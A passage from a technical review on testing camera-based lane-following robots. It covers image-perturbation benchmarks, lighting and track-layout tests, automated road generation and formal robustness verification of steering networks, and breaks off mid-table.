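These tests changed the scene, but Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) changed the image itself while a simulated car drove. For *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, they found 38 kinds of image change, or perturbation, in earlier research and kept 32 that left a valid driving scene. They increased each one until a person could no longer understand the picture, set the maximum just below that level, and divided the range into five strengths.

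One DAVE-2 network was trained to control steering and throttle in each of two simulators, Donkey Car and Udacity. Each network then drove ten test roads at each of five strengths of every perturbation, which gave 50 runs per perturbation. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. The table shows average success for the perturbations most relevant to light and cameras.

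| Change to the image | Donkey Car simulator | Udacity simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 96% | 92% |
| Contrast | 52% | 90% |
| White balance | 92% | 94% |
| Gaussian noise (grain) | 98% | 86% |
| Increased colour saturation | 46% | 68% |
| Greyscale | 88% | 66% |
| Histogram equalisation (spreading out the brightness values) | 74% | 52% |

In the Donkey Car simulator, the car failed 24 of 50 runs with altered contrast and two with altered brightness. The variation between contrast strengths reported by Lambertenghi and colleagues implies that the car completed at least 18 of the 20 runs at two strengths and at most 3 of the 20 at two others. They describe the contrast change as increasing the difference between light and dark, so the strongest versions may have clipped many pixels, which would explain the sudden drop in completed runs. They did not investigate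 the cause.

Changes in contrast and brightness had almost the same effect in the Udacity simulator, so contrast does not necessarily matter more than brightness in general. The strengths of the changes are also based on human judgement, so the strongest brightness change may not be comparable with the strongest contrast change. All 27 failures with increased saturation in the Donkey Car simulator were timeouts, which would not happen to a robot with a fixed speed setting.

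Driving can also get worse without the success rate falling. Grain left the Donkey Car network's success rate at 98%, but it raised jitter on successful runs from 2.5% to 9.4%. Jitter measures how fast the car's offset from the lane centre changes.

### Fine-tuning on altered images

The second experiment tested whether training on these perturbations would help the network in conditions it had not been trained on. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a DAVE-2 network in the Udacity simulator's normal light and tested it on new roads in eight conditions. They created four of the conditions, from dawn to "dark/overcast", by changing the simulated sky and the strength of the light.

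The network then drove on two more roads while software altered its images. In the background, a conventional controller with access to the car's exact position computed the correct commands. The researchers trained the network on these images and commands for one epoch, a single pass through the data, and tested it again.

| Simulated condition | Success before fine-tuning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
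| Normal light | 64% | 78% |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% |
| Moonshine | 21% | 78% |
| Starry | 21% | 78% |
| Dark/overcast | 5% | 85% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% |

The 5% success rate for "dark/overcast" may be a misprint, although the paper's text repeats it. The same table lists only seven failures in that condition, which would be 50% success on 14 roads. Every other percentage fits a total of 14, but the text describes 15 roads. The "starry" result is safer to rely on because the network went from completing three roads to eleven, a change too large to attribute to chance.

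The perturbations probably helped because several of them change the brightness and colour of the whole picture, as the simulated night scenes mostly did. When the same view appears in many versions with the same correct steering, the network can reduce its error by relying on features they share, such as the shape of the lane. After fine-tuning, the network scored 78% in five of the eight conditions, including normal light, which suggests difficult roads caused most of the remaining failures.

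Some of the improvement may be unrelated to lighting. The fine-tuning data came from new roads and, as in DAgger, from wherever the network steered the car, which can improve driving even when the images are unaltered. The experiment did not include a network fine-tuned on clean images from the same two roads, which would have separated the two effects. Jitter in normal light rose from 2.3% to 5.2%, although these averages cover only successful runs and the fine-tuned network completed more of the roads.

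The same approach helped a network that labels each pixel by type, such as road or vehicle. Its overlap with the correct labels rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. Even without the approach, its score had not dropped in simulated morning, overcast and sunset scenes.

These results do not show that the fine-tuned network would work under real lamps and window light. A renderer can darken a scene without adding sensor noise, motion blur, flicker or exposure lag. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot fully reproduce the noise and wear of real sensors, and that the gains may not carry over to the real world.

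### Tests with real cameras and lamps

Automatic exposure can compensate for large changes in steady light. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) pointed the camera of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, at a printed 1:12-scale road under 12 combinations of studio lamps, ceiling lights and daylight, ranging from 15 to 1,210 lux. The images looked similar in the ten brighter conditions, all at 252 lux or more, and differed only at 160 and 15 lux. The steering output for the same scene was 23.9 to 24.5 degrees in the brighter conditions, and 20.7 and 20.2 degrees in the two darkest. Switching the studio lamps from one side to the other changed it by only 0.1 degrees.

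The road had a printed patch designed to make the system steer left, so these angles do not show how light affects ordinary driving. The camera was also fixed on a tripod, so the test could not reveal blur or exposure lag.

In *Vision-Based Lane Following and Traffic Sign Recognition for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Vehicles*, Islam and Kabir (2026) drove a Raspberry Pi car for five minutes at 283 lux and again at 488 lux. Its typical offset was almost the same, at 20.2 and 19.5 pixels. However, the car found the track with colour thresholds, not a neural network, and the researchers retuned them by hand for each light level. The car's own lane tracker also measured the offset, so the measurements would not reveal an error in the tracker.

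The same car used a neural network to recognise traffic signs. The network was 98.8% accurate on recorded images, but on the car it was 90.0% accurate at 283 lux and 85.7% at 488 lux. Islam and Kabir attribute the lower accuracy in brighter light to glare, reflections and possibly too few training images in that light. The two percentages from the car are consistent with a test of 70 signs at each light level, in which case the network recognised only three fewer signs in the brighter light.

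*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* reports tests of a physical JetBot on four miniature routes. The robot completed 32 of 40 runs normally, but only 9 of 40 after the researchers added patches imitating road damage or shadows from overhead lamps. The results combine the patches and the shadows, so the effect of shadows alone is unknown. The robot used a lane detector and updated its steering only every half second, so a standard JetBot might do better or worse.

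In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), a robot arm completed a cup-handling task in 8 of 10 attempts when software darkened its camera images, but failed all 20 attempts when the researchers dimmed the room. Although the two conditions may not have been equally dark, the result is a good reason not to replace a test in a dim room with digitally darkened images.

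### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps with | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images in varied light | Real shadows, noise and colour casts | Recording time; covers only the light that occurred |
| Augmentation (altered copies of training images) | Overall brightness, contrast and colour | Copies may not resemble real light |
| Fixed exposure | Lag, and windows that darken the path | Narrow range of light |
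| Automatic exposure | Slow changes over a wide range | Lag; responds to the whole picture |
| Normalising each image | Scaling and shifting of pixel values | Amplifies noise; cannot restore clipped areas |
| Greyscale | Colour casts | Loses lines that differ from the floor only in colour |
| Onboard lamp | Dim rooms | Reflections, uneven light and power use |

Collecting images in varied light is the most direct remedy, because each image reflects the real camera's noise, blur and exposure settings. A builder can record some laps at each end of the declared light range and others with shadows across the track.

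Augmenting existing images takes less work than recording new ones under different lighting. For each training image, software can multiply the pixel values by a random a between 0.6 and 1.4, add a random b between −0.1 and 0.1, and keep the original label. It can also darken random patches to imitate shadows. But darkening a clipped area in software only turns it grey, whereas reducing the real light would bring back the markings inside it.

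The evidence for augmentation outside simulated weather is mixed. In the lane-detection benchmark, random colour changes and four other standard methods each improved accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. For *Developing, Analyzing, and Evaluating Vehicular Lane Keeping Algorithms Under Dynamic Lighting* (2024), Khalfin, Volgren and colleagues drove a full-size electric vehicle round a car park. They collected images in different light and weather and made nine altered copies of each image. Their steering network still failed on the inner lane, while a system that first picked out the lane lines completed five laps of both lanes. They did not test the steering network without augmentation, so augmentation may still have helped.

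During driving, they also ran the network on the original picture and on two copies with altered brightness and contrast, then removed outliers from the outputs and averaged the rest. This triples the computation. On a Donkey Car's Jetson Nano, three successive passes through the small TEACar network would take about 37 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames.

*Behavioral Cloning Models Reality Check for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a team tried darkening random regions of the training images by half, then dropped augmentation, partly because the training loss was much lower without it. This is weak evidence against augmentation, because altered images are harder to fit and we should expect a higher training loss even if the network drives better.

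The right exposure setting depends on the declared light range. If a room stays between 300 and 600 lux, a builder can fix the exposure to suit 450 lux. The scaling factor then ranges from 0.67 to 1.33, which changes the five-pixel network's output on a straight by at most 0.7 degrees either way. A room with changing daylight probably needs automatic exposure.

One compromise is to fix the exposure time at 10 milliseconds, which limits blur and removes 100 Hz flicker, and let automatic gain handle changes in brightness. libcamera's *Design of Exposure and Gain controls* allows this because exposure time and gain have separate automatic or manual settings. The picture will be grainy in dim light and may clip in very bright light, because libcamera's gain cannot go below 1.

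Normalisation means subtracting each image's own mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the pixel values vary. It exactly cancels a uniform change in contrast and brightness, x′ = ax + b, provided a is positive and no pixels clip. A shadow over half the picture still changes the result, because it scales only some of the pixels. The network also needs to be trained on normalised images. In the perturbation benchmark, histogram equalisation and greyscale conversion both reduced success, but those networks had trained on ordinary colour images, so the results do not show how well either works as a remedy.

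A stronger form of normalisation extracts the line before the network runs. Rajguru, Collander and Beksi (2020), in *Camera-Based Adaptive Trajectory Guidance via Neural Networks*, used about 20 labelled images in varied light to learn a colour threshold for an indoor robot. Their network received only a small black-and-white picture of the line. The turning commands from their better network differed from a human driver's by an average of 0.244 in low light and 0.266 in full light, on a scale normalised for speed. Each new line colour needs its own threshold, and a reflection of the right colour and brightness would be extracted as part of the line.

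The robot arm used a separate network to restore its images. In the dimmed room, it succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts across two tasks with restoration and in none without it. Restoration and the related image processing took 5.5 to 9.7 milliseconds per step on the robot's computer. Nobody has shown the same benefit for a small path follower, but the delay would be acceptable, since the 1:16 car travels at most 1.4 cm in that time.

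An onboard lamp makes a robot less dependent on room lighting. *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025) warns that a poorly controlled lamp causes reflections and overexposure and uses significant power. NightHawk therefore adjusts lamp brightness and exposure time together. A lamp also lights the floor unevenly. Floor 30 cm from a small lamp receives at least 11 times as much light as floor 1 m away, so the nearby floor may appear pure white in the image while the path ahead stays dark. The lamp should be on during data collection too, or its light will be another difference from the training images.

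### A lighting test matrix

The matrix below covers the operating conditions declared earlier for the 1:16 car: 300 to 600 lux, 3,500 to 4,500 K, blinds closed, and no shadow darker than half the surrounding light. Most tests change only one condition, so that the likely cause of a failure is clear. Testing every combination of three light levels, three colour temperatures, three shadow arrangements and two lamp positions would take 54 set-ups instead of ten.

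| Test | Set-up | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference | 450 lux, 4,000 K, even light | Baseline for the other tests |
| 2. Dim | 300 lux | Blur, grain, weak steering in bends |
| 3. Bright | 600 lux | Markings that clip |
| 4. Warm | 450 lux, 3,500 K | Steering bias from a colour cast |
| 5. Cool | 450 lux, 4,500 K | Steering bias from a colour cast |
| 6. Shadow across the path | 600 lux, 300 in shadow, at the start of a bend | A swerve or a late turn |
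| 7. Shadow along the path | 600 lux, 300 in shadow, edge 10 cm from the marking | Car follows the shadow edge |
| 8. Sudden change | Switch between 600 and 300 lux during a bend | Exposure lag |
| 9. Reflection | 600 lux, lamp reflected on the marking | Car loses the line or follows the streak |
| 10. Combination | 3,500 K, shadow along the path, lamp reflected on the marking | Faults absent from the single tests |

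The first round uses a parked car. The builder marks ten positions on the track, including some near its edges and some in bends, and records 100 frames at each position in every set-up. For test 8, the recording starts once the light has settled. If the average steering output differs from the reference by more than 1.5 degrees, the error exceeds the network's whole tolerance before the car moves. The spread of the 100 outputs shows the effect of grain and flicker. The exposure time and gain saved with each frame show whether the camera has reached its limits.

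Blur and exposure lag appear only when the car is moving, so the set-ups also need driving tests. Five laps in each direction in each of the ten set-ups make 100 laps, or about 13 minutes of driving at 1.4 m/s. If all ten laps in a set-up are clean, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 26% per lap, so this round can only reveal serious faults. The builder can then run the two worst set-ups for longer. If laps are independent, 59 clean laps in one set-up lower its bound to 5% and take about eight minutes.

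A useful further test is to dim the lamps below 300 lux in steps until the car fails. A car that still drives well at 150 lux has a comfortable margin, but one that fails at 280 lux could leave its lane because of an ageing lamp or an inaccurate light meter. If the car fails inside the declared range, the builder can exclude that condition, for example by banning shadows along the path, or retrain the network with images collected in that condition. A retrained network has to go through the whole matrix again.

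## What changes in the track do to the network

A network that passes every lighting test may still fail when someone tapes out a new track. On an 11 m loop, 20 training laps show the same bends, lines, floor and furniture 20 times. The network can reduce its training error by using any feature that correlates with the correct steering angle, whether or not that feature is part of the path. Most of the tests below change one such feature without changing the correct steering angle.

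### Bends

If every bend in training has a radius of 60 cm, the 1:16 car needs about 16 degrees of steering in each one, so a network can do well with three outputs: 16 degrees left, straight ahead and 16 degrees right. A 90 cm bend needs only 11 degrees. If the network still outputs 16 degrees there, the car reaches the inside edge of its lane in just over half a second, unless the network corrects the steering using later images.

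Before driving, a builder can check whether the network steers less on wider curves. The builder tapes arcs with radii of 45, 60, 90 and 120 cm, parks the car in the middle of each, and compares the steering output with atan(wheelbase/radius). For a wheelbase of about 17 cm, this gives 21, 16, 11 and 8 degrees. The outputs may differ from these values because drivers turn in early, but they should fall steadily as the radius grows.

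The order of the bends affects a single-image network only by changing what appears in each image. If a straight always separated the bends in training, an S-bend produces images unlike those in training, because the opposite curve is in view while the car is still turning. A network that takes several frames as input can also learn the order itself. An S-bend made from arcs used in training tests for both effects.

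### Three right turns and one left

Direction is the easiest imbalance to create by accident. Take an 11 m loop with three right-hand bends of 135 degrees and one left-hand bend of 45 degrees, all with a 60 cm radius. The right turns exceed the left by 360 degrees, as they must on a simple loop driven clockwise. The right-hand bends are 4.24 m long in total, the left-hand bend 0.47 m and the straights 6.29 m. With an image every 7 cm, 20 laps give these labels:

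| Steering label | Recorded | Mirrored copies | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16° right | 1,212 | 135 | 1,347 |
| Straight | 1,796 | 1,796 | 3,592 |
| 16° left | 135 | 1,212 | 1,347 |
| Average | 5.5° right | 5.5° left | 0° |

Right-hand labels outnumber left-hand ones by nine to one. Training with squared error pulls uncertain predictions towards the average label, so a patch of glare that hides the path could make this network steer about 5 degrees right on a straight. Mirroring the recordings brings the average to zero. Recording half the laps in the other direction does too, and it uses real views of the room instead of mirrored ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) mirrored their recordings from a track with five right-hand and two left-hand curves.

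Driving the loop backwards tests whether the network steers equally well in both directions, but it also changes the background, and the car itself may turn less sharply to one side. The network can be checked separately offline by running it on each recorded image and its mirror image, which should give equal and opposite outputs. If the network steers 1 degree right on an image of a straight and 2 degrees right on the mirror image, it pulls right by 1.5 degrees, the car's whole tolerance. If the outputs balance but the car still fails on the reversed loop, the steering linkage or the changed background is the more likely cause.

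### Lane lines, gaps and crossings

In a bend, one of the lane lines may leave the picture. A network trained on a 52 cm lane can then learn to keep 26 cm from the line that remains. In a 40 cm lane this puts the car 6 cm off centre, and the cross-track allowance has shrunk from 15.2 to 9.2 cm. A tester can check for this by parking the car in the middle of each lane and covering one line at a time with floor-coloured paper. The output should stay close to zero.

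The width of a line can also act as a cue to distance. A 3 cm line 45 cm away looks as wide as a 2 cm line 30 cm away, so the network may treat a wide line as a near one and steer away from it. Laying wider tape over one line of a straight section shows whether it does.

A builder can test the effect of colour by altering recorded images instead of the track. Converting the images to greyscale cut one simulated network's success rate to 66%, so that network evidently used colour. Lambertenghi and colleagues' software can also swap the colour channels, draw dotted lines and paste black rectangles over the picture. A black rectangle imitates a missing line poorly because it adds strong edges, so it is better to copy a patch of bare floor over the line.

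The car can cross a longer gap in the lines on a straight than in a bend, because driving straight ahead is correct there. In a bend with a 60 cm radius, a car that drives straight ahead reaches the edge of its lane after about 45 cm, or a third of a second. Gaps therefore need testing in bends, first in one line and then in both, starting at 10 cm and increasing in 10 cm steps.

At a crossing, the lane lines stop and other lines run across the path. If every line in training ran along the path, the network may turn to follow a line that crosses it. Laying a strip of tape across a straight section of track, first at 90 degrees and then at 45, tests for this without a full junction.

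### The floor and the room

The five-pixel network used earlier to explain lighting steers 0 degrees for a centred line on a floor of brightness 0.2. With the same line on a paler floor of brightness 0.5, it steers 3 degrees right. Floor texture can also mislead a network. If the builder taped the track along the joints between floor tiles, the network may be following the joints instead of the tape. Moving the track half a tile sideways and turning it by 30 degrees takes the tape off the joints, so the builder can see which one the network follows.

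The network can use the background as a cue to the robot's position on the loop. If a door is always in view before the left-hand bend, the door predicts the turn as well as the lines do. A quick test is to paint everything above the floor grey in recorded images, but a grey band is also unfamiliar to the network, so a change in steering does not prove that it was using landmarks. Pasting in the background from another part of the same room is more informative. The strongest test is to rotate the whole track by 90 degrees in the room and drive it. The change of background is one possible cause of the failure of a physical Donkey Car in a second room, where the floor and the lane lines had also changed.

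### A JetRacer on a track with hidden and missing lines

Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, tested a JetRacer on a track of tatami mats with several of these faults at once. The track had reflective surfaces, lines hidden in places, missing lane segments, artificial snow and slippery patches of oil.

The researchers trained the controllers by reinforcement learning (trial and error to earn a higher score) rather than by copying recorded steering. They used the CARLA simulator, where they reduced tyre grip, added snowflakes and randomly removed lane markings. An opposing network, trained to make the car drive badly, contributed a tenth of each steering and throttle command. The researchers then fine-tuned the controllers on a limited set of real drives.

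On 50 simulated routes with even less grip, the best controller had a typical error of 0.23 m, against 0.42 m for a standard method. Scaled by lane width, 0.23 m is equivalent to about 3.4 cm on a 52 cm track. For the physical track, Aghdasian and colleagues report only that this controller followed the path more steadily than their other new one and recovered better from disturbances. They don't report how many runs they did or how many failed, and one track had all the faults, so the effect of the missing segments alone is unknown.

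The result also transfers poorly to an ordinary JetRacer. The best controller receives the car's speed, heading and offset from the lane centre as well as the camera image, and the test car carried a second camera to track its own motion. Those inputs may let a controller steer across a gap where no lines are visible, which a network with only the front camera cannot do.

Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, also used reinforcement learning in simulation, where it cut a Duckiebot's average offset on a small loop from 10.4 to 3.1 cm. They then drove the physical robot on a small loop, a zig-zag and a loop with obstacles, but published only a video of those drives.

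### Generating test roads automatically

Taping out a new layout by hand is slow, whereas a simulator can build one from a short list of numbers. Biagiola and colleagues describe a road by nine control points and join them with a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through all but the first and last. A search then looks for difficult roads:

1. Generate some random roads, drive the network along each, and record how close the car came to leaving its lane.
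2. Sort the roads into the cells of a grid according to their sharpest curvature and number of turns.
3. Pick a road, move its control points, and check that the new road is valid.
4. Drive the new road. Keep it if its cell is empty or if the car came closer to the edge than on the road already there.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the time runs out.

The grid stops the search from returning many versions of the same bad bend. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, search directly for the largest cross-track error. They describe each road by the angles and lengths of its segments, and create new roads by changing one of these values or by swapping the tails of two roads.

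Biagiola and colleagues require a valid road to fit in a fixed square and not cross itself. The validity check also needs a limit on how sharply the road bends. If neighbouring control points are s apart and the road changes direction by θ at the middle of three points, the circle through them has a radius of s / (2 sin(θ/2)). For points 50 cm apart, a 37-degree change gives a radius of 79 cm. If the search increases the change to 53 degrees, the radius falls to 56 cm, below the 60 cm minimum declared for the 1:16 car. The spline can bend more sharply between the points, so the final check should use the curve itself.

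A geometric check cannot show that a car can follow the road at the chosen speed. A conventional controller that knows the car's exact position can serve as a reference driver. If it also leaves the lane, the road is too hard and the builder should discard it. This check matters because an example grid from Sorokin and colleagues includes failures at a curvature of 0.32 per metre, a radius of about 3 m, which is tighter than most real cars can turn. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes a different check, used in a study of altered images, in which the network first had to complete all ten generated roads with clean images. That check is unsuitable here because the aim is to find roads on which the network fails.

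None of these roads has a junction. In *Elite Lanes*, Morys-Magiera, Długosz and Skruch (2026) evolve small road networks with intersections and multiple routes between places. These networks would suit a robot that takes turning commands.

### What the road generators found

*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) describes a competition in which three road generators each had three hours to generate roads that would make two drivers leave their lane. One driver was a DAVE-2 camera network, and the other was a rule-based program supplied with the BeamNG simulator. The table gives averages over six runs.

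| Generator | Roads tried on camera network | Failures | Roads tried on rule-based driver | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 204 | 16.8 | 312 | 41.2 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 232 | 2.3 | 343 | 48.8 |
| OptAngle | 243 | 3.0 | 366 | 167.2 |

OptAngle found by far the most failures of the rule-based driver but only three of the camera network. CRAG won because it found more failures of the camera network, and more varied ones. It systematically combines road features to choose a general type of road, then searches for an exact shape. The results for the two drivers are not directly comparable because the drivers had different speed limits (25 km/h for the network, 70 km/h for the program) and different rules for failure. Even so, roads that are hard for one driver may be a weak test of another.

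Recent competitions have moved from making roads to choosing among existing ones. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which five tools selected roads. In the two 2026 contests, tools had to order the roads so that failures came early. Only one tool entered the SBFT contest (*SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026). Four entered the ICST contest, which drew on 32,580 roads (*ICST Tool Competition 2026*, Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026). RoadFury, the best of the four, placed failing roads about a fifth of the way down the list on average, compared with halfway in random order. The first failure took 52 seconds of simulated driving to find instead of 146.

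Saving a minute and a half matters little when a lap takes eight seconds, but a good ordering would help someone who needs an hour to tape each layout. These rankings come from BeamNG's own driver and use only the shape of the road. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 6,122 roads from the same collection. Whether the car left its lane was most strongly related to the road's length (an absolute correlation of 0.71) and its number of left turns (0.59), and less to its sharpest angle (0.35). Longer roads usually contain more turns, so the 0.59 does not show that left turns are especially difficult. The data do not cover line colour, floors or backgrounds.

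### Whether the failures carry over

Many generated failures do not even carry over to another simulator. Sorokin and colleagues searched for failures of three lane-keeping systems, then drove a sample of the failing roads five times in each simulator they had not used in the search. They counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed every time. On average, they confirmed 47% of the failures found using a single simulator and 70% of those found using two simulators together.

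A higher share is to be expected because the second simulator had already filtered out many doubtful failures. For DAVE-2, a search in the Udacity simulator alone found about as many confirmed failures as the best pair. The share for DAVE-2 also depended on the pair of simulators. It was 99% with BeamNG and Donkey Car but 55% with BeamNG and Udacity. The search was still worthwhile because all three systems had driven 16 ready-made roads ten times in each simulator without failing.

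No one knows how many of these failures would occur on a physical track. The competitions and the tests by Sorokin and colleagues and by Biagiola and colleagues took place entirely in simulation. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) cites evidence that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the matching physical vehicle. A builder can treat generated failures as suggestions for which roads to tape next. Testing the robot on five difficult roads from different cells of the grid, and on five that the network drove well, would show whether the roads ranked harder in simulation are also harder on the real floor.

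### Leaving out one track at a time

Leave-one-track-out testing shows how the network handles a new layout, which a validation lap on the training track cannot do. With four layouts, the builder trains a network on three, drives it on the fourth, and repeats this until each layout has been the test track once. All images of the test track must stay out of training, including those from laps in the other direction. The builder also has to choose the number of training passes and the image alterations without looking at the results on the test track.

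The choice of layouts determines what the test measures. Suppose the four tracks have bends with radii of 45, 60, 90 and 120 cm. Leaving the 60 cm track out of training tests whether the network can handle a radius between those it has seen. Leaving out the 45 cm track tests whether it can handle a sharper bend than any in training, which is usually harder. If all four tracks use white tape in the same room, none of these tests covers yellow tape or another room, which need their own held-out sets.

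Even if the network passes on all four tracks, and they are a random sample of the tracks it will meet, its failure rate on new tracks could be as high as 53%, with 95% confidence. More laps on the same four tracks do not lower that figure. The builder will probably train the final network on all four layouts, which makes it a fifth network that none of the tests covered directly. It can be tested on one further layout that is kept back until the end.

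The grid used in road generation is also a good way to record what the tests covered. The entries below are illustrative.

| Bend radius | White lines, 2 cm | Yellow lines, 2 cm | White lines with 30 cm gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cm | 3 failures in 10 laps | Not tested | Not tested |
| 60 cm | 59 clean laps | 10 clean laps | 10 clean laps |
| 90 cm | 59 clean laps | 10 clean laps | Not tested |
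| 120 cm | 10 clean laps | Not tested | Not tested |

From this record, the builder could declare bends of 60 to 90 cm with continuous white 2 cm lines in the tested room. The declaration could cover both directions if the laps were split between them. The ten clean laps with yellow lines are compatible with a failure rate of 26% per lap, so the builder would need to drive more laps with yellow lines before declaring them. A single range such as "45 to 120 cm, white or yellow" would hide the failures at 45 cm and the lack of yellow-line tests at 45 or 120 cm.

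## Verifying the network around a single image

A proof covers a whole set of images at once, unlike the tests described so far. The simplest set is one stored image and every image that differs from it only slightly.

### Local robustness

Let x₀ be the stored image, N(x₀) the network's output for it, and ε the most that any pixel may change. The network is locally robust at x₀ if no such change moves the output by more than a limit δ:

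for every image x: if |x − x₀| ≤ ε in every pixel, then |N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ δ

The builder chooses both limits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 lets each pixel change by about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The right δ depends on the vehicle. For a network that steers the 1:16 car, the steering tolerance of 1.5 degrees is a natural value, although a larger error may be harmless if it lasts only a frame or two.

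There are too many images to test one by one. A 112 by 112 greyscale image has 12,544 pixels, so even if each pixel took only its lowest or highest allowed value, there would be 2^12,544 images.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that most research on robustness concerns networks that sort images into categories. A classifier passes as long as the right category keeps the highest score. Its scores can therefore change a good deal without affecting the result, whereas any change in a steering network's output changes the steering.

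The formula compares the network's output on the stored image with its outputs on neighbouring images, without using the label. A network that makes the same 10-degree steering error on all of these images therefore counts as perfectly robust. If the formula holds, the actual error on any neighbour is at most δ plus the error on the stored image.

### Carrying a range through two neurons

A very small network is enough to show how the proof works. It takes one pixel, x, and outputs a steering angle in degrees. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero.

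h₁ = ReLU(20x − 9)
h₂ = ReLU(20x − 10)
steering = h₁ − h₂

If the stored pixel is 0.5, then h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the network steers 1 degree. With an ε of 0.1, the pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

Interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. The input to the first neuron runs from −1 to 3, so h₁ runs from 0 to 3. The input to the second runs from −2 to 2, so h₂ runs from 0 to 2. The lowest steering value is therefore 0 − 2 = −2 and the highest is 3 − 0 = 3. By this calculation, the steering might change by as much as 3 degrees, twice the car's tolerance.

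The range is valid but too wide, because the interval calculation treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. h₁ reaches 3 only when the pixel is 0.6, and at that brightness h₂ is 2, not 0.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the connection by writing each limit as a straight line in x. The graph of a ReLU is flat and then rises, so a line joining the two ends of its range never falls below it. For the lower limit, the neuron's own input will do, because a ReLU never outputs less than its input. (Zero would also be valid, but gives a wider range here.) This gives:

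20x − 9 ≤ h₁ ≤ 15x − 6
20x − 10 ≤ h₂ ≤ 10x − 4

The steering is at most the upper line for h₁ minus the lower line for h₂. That is (15x − 6) − (20x − 10) = 4 − 5x, which never exceeds 2. It is at least (20x − 9) − (10x − 4) = 10x − 5, which never falls below −1. The range has shrunk to between −1 and 2.

Splitting the input range in two narrows the computed steering range further. If the pixel is between 0.4 and 0.5, the second neuron's input is never positive, so h₂ is 0 and the steering equals h₁, which runs from 0 to 1. If the pixel is between 0.5 and 0.6, neither neuron has a negative input, so the ReLUs change nothing and the steering is (20x − 9) − (20x − 10), which is exactly 1.

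| Calculation | Range of steering | Largest change from 1° | Within 1.5°? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2° to 3° | 3° | Not shown |
| Linear bounds | −1° to 2° | 2° | Not shown |
| Linear bounds on each half | 0° to 1° | 1° | Certified |

Every row uses the same network. The computed range is never narrower than the true one, so a loose bound cannot cause a bad network to be certified, though it can keep a good one from passing.

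Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN, an algorithm that computes linear bounds on a network's outputs, on their simulated Tesla's steering networks. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, describes CROWN as combining interval arithmetic with linear constraints carried backwards through the layers. α-CROWN refines this by searching for the best slopes for the lower linear bounds, and β-CROWN adds splitting.

Splitting every pixel's range in half would produce 2^12,544 pieces for a 112 by 112 image, so tools usually split on neurons instead, treating negative and positive inputs to a neuron as separate cases. In the example, splitting on the second neuron gives the same two halves. According to MathWorks, enough splits make the bounds exact for a network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, but this can take considerable memory and time.

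Deeper networks have looser bounds, because each layer's bounds are calculated from the overly wide ranges of the layer before. Ghalan and colleagues found that deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of neurons. A builder who needs a larger network that can still be verified is therefore better off widening the existing layers before adding new ones.

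### A JetBot on LEGO roads

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* describes an attempt to verify a real path follower, a JetBot on LEGO roads. The Maynooth University researchers collected 385 images at various positions on road plates with a line down the middle, varying the lighting and track layout.

They designed the network with verification in mind. They shrank the images from 224 to 112 pixels square and converted them to greyscale. Each of the network's two convolutional layers has a single 3 by 3 filter and is followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of four neighbouring values. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to an x and a y, and a tanh function squeezes each output into the range −1 to 1. The network has about 234,000 weights, compared with 11 million in JetBot's usual ResNet-18.

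The researchers trained it twice, for 100 passes through the data each time. The first version learned only from the labelled images. For the second, they added the robustness property to the loss:

loss = mean squared error + λ × constraint loss

The constraint loss measures how badly the network breaks the robustness property. Computing it takes two steps:

1. A search called projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for a counterexample. It works out, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make the violation worse. It then changes all the pixels slightly in those directions, brings any that have moved too far back within ε, and repeats.
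2. A differentiable logic turns the property into a number that training can reduce. Ordinary logic gives only true or false, which doesn't indicate how to improve the weights. The researchers used Gödel logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, so a requirement that x and y both stay within δ is only as true as the worse of the two.

The weight λ matters because the two parts of the loss can conflict. For example, a network that outputs the same point for every image satisfies the robustness property but cannot follow a path. The researchers used GradNorm, which adjusts λ during training to balance the two parts. They used the counterexamples only for the constraint loss and computed the mean squared error from the original images.

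The constrained network satisfied the property far more often than the ordinary one and made better predictions on the altered images. These results come from a search, which can miss the worst image, so the researchers tried to prove the property for both networks.

Most of the tools failed before they could compute a bound. The team found α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, unsuitable for regression without modification. They then tried DNNV, a program that gives several verifiers a common interface, but managed to install only four of them:

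| Verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| BaB | Could not handle the network's structure |
| Reluplex | Could not handle the network's structure |
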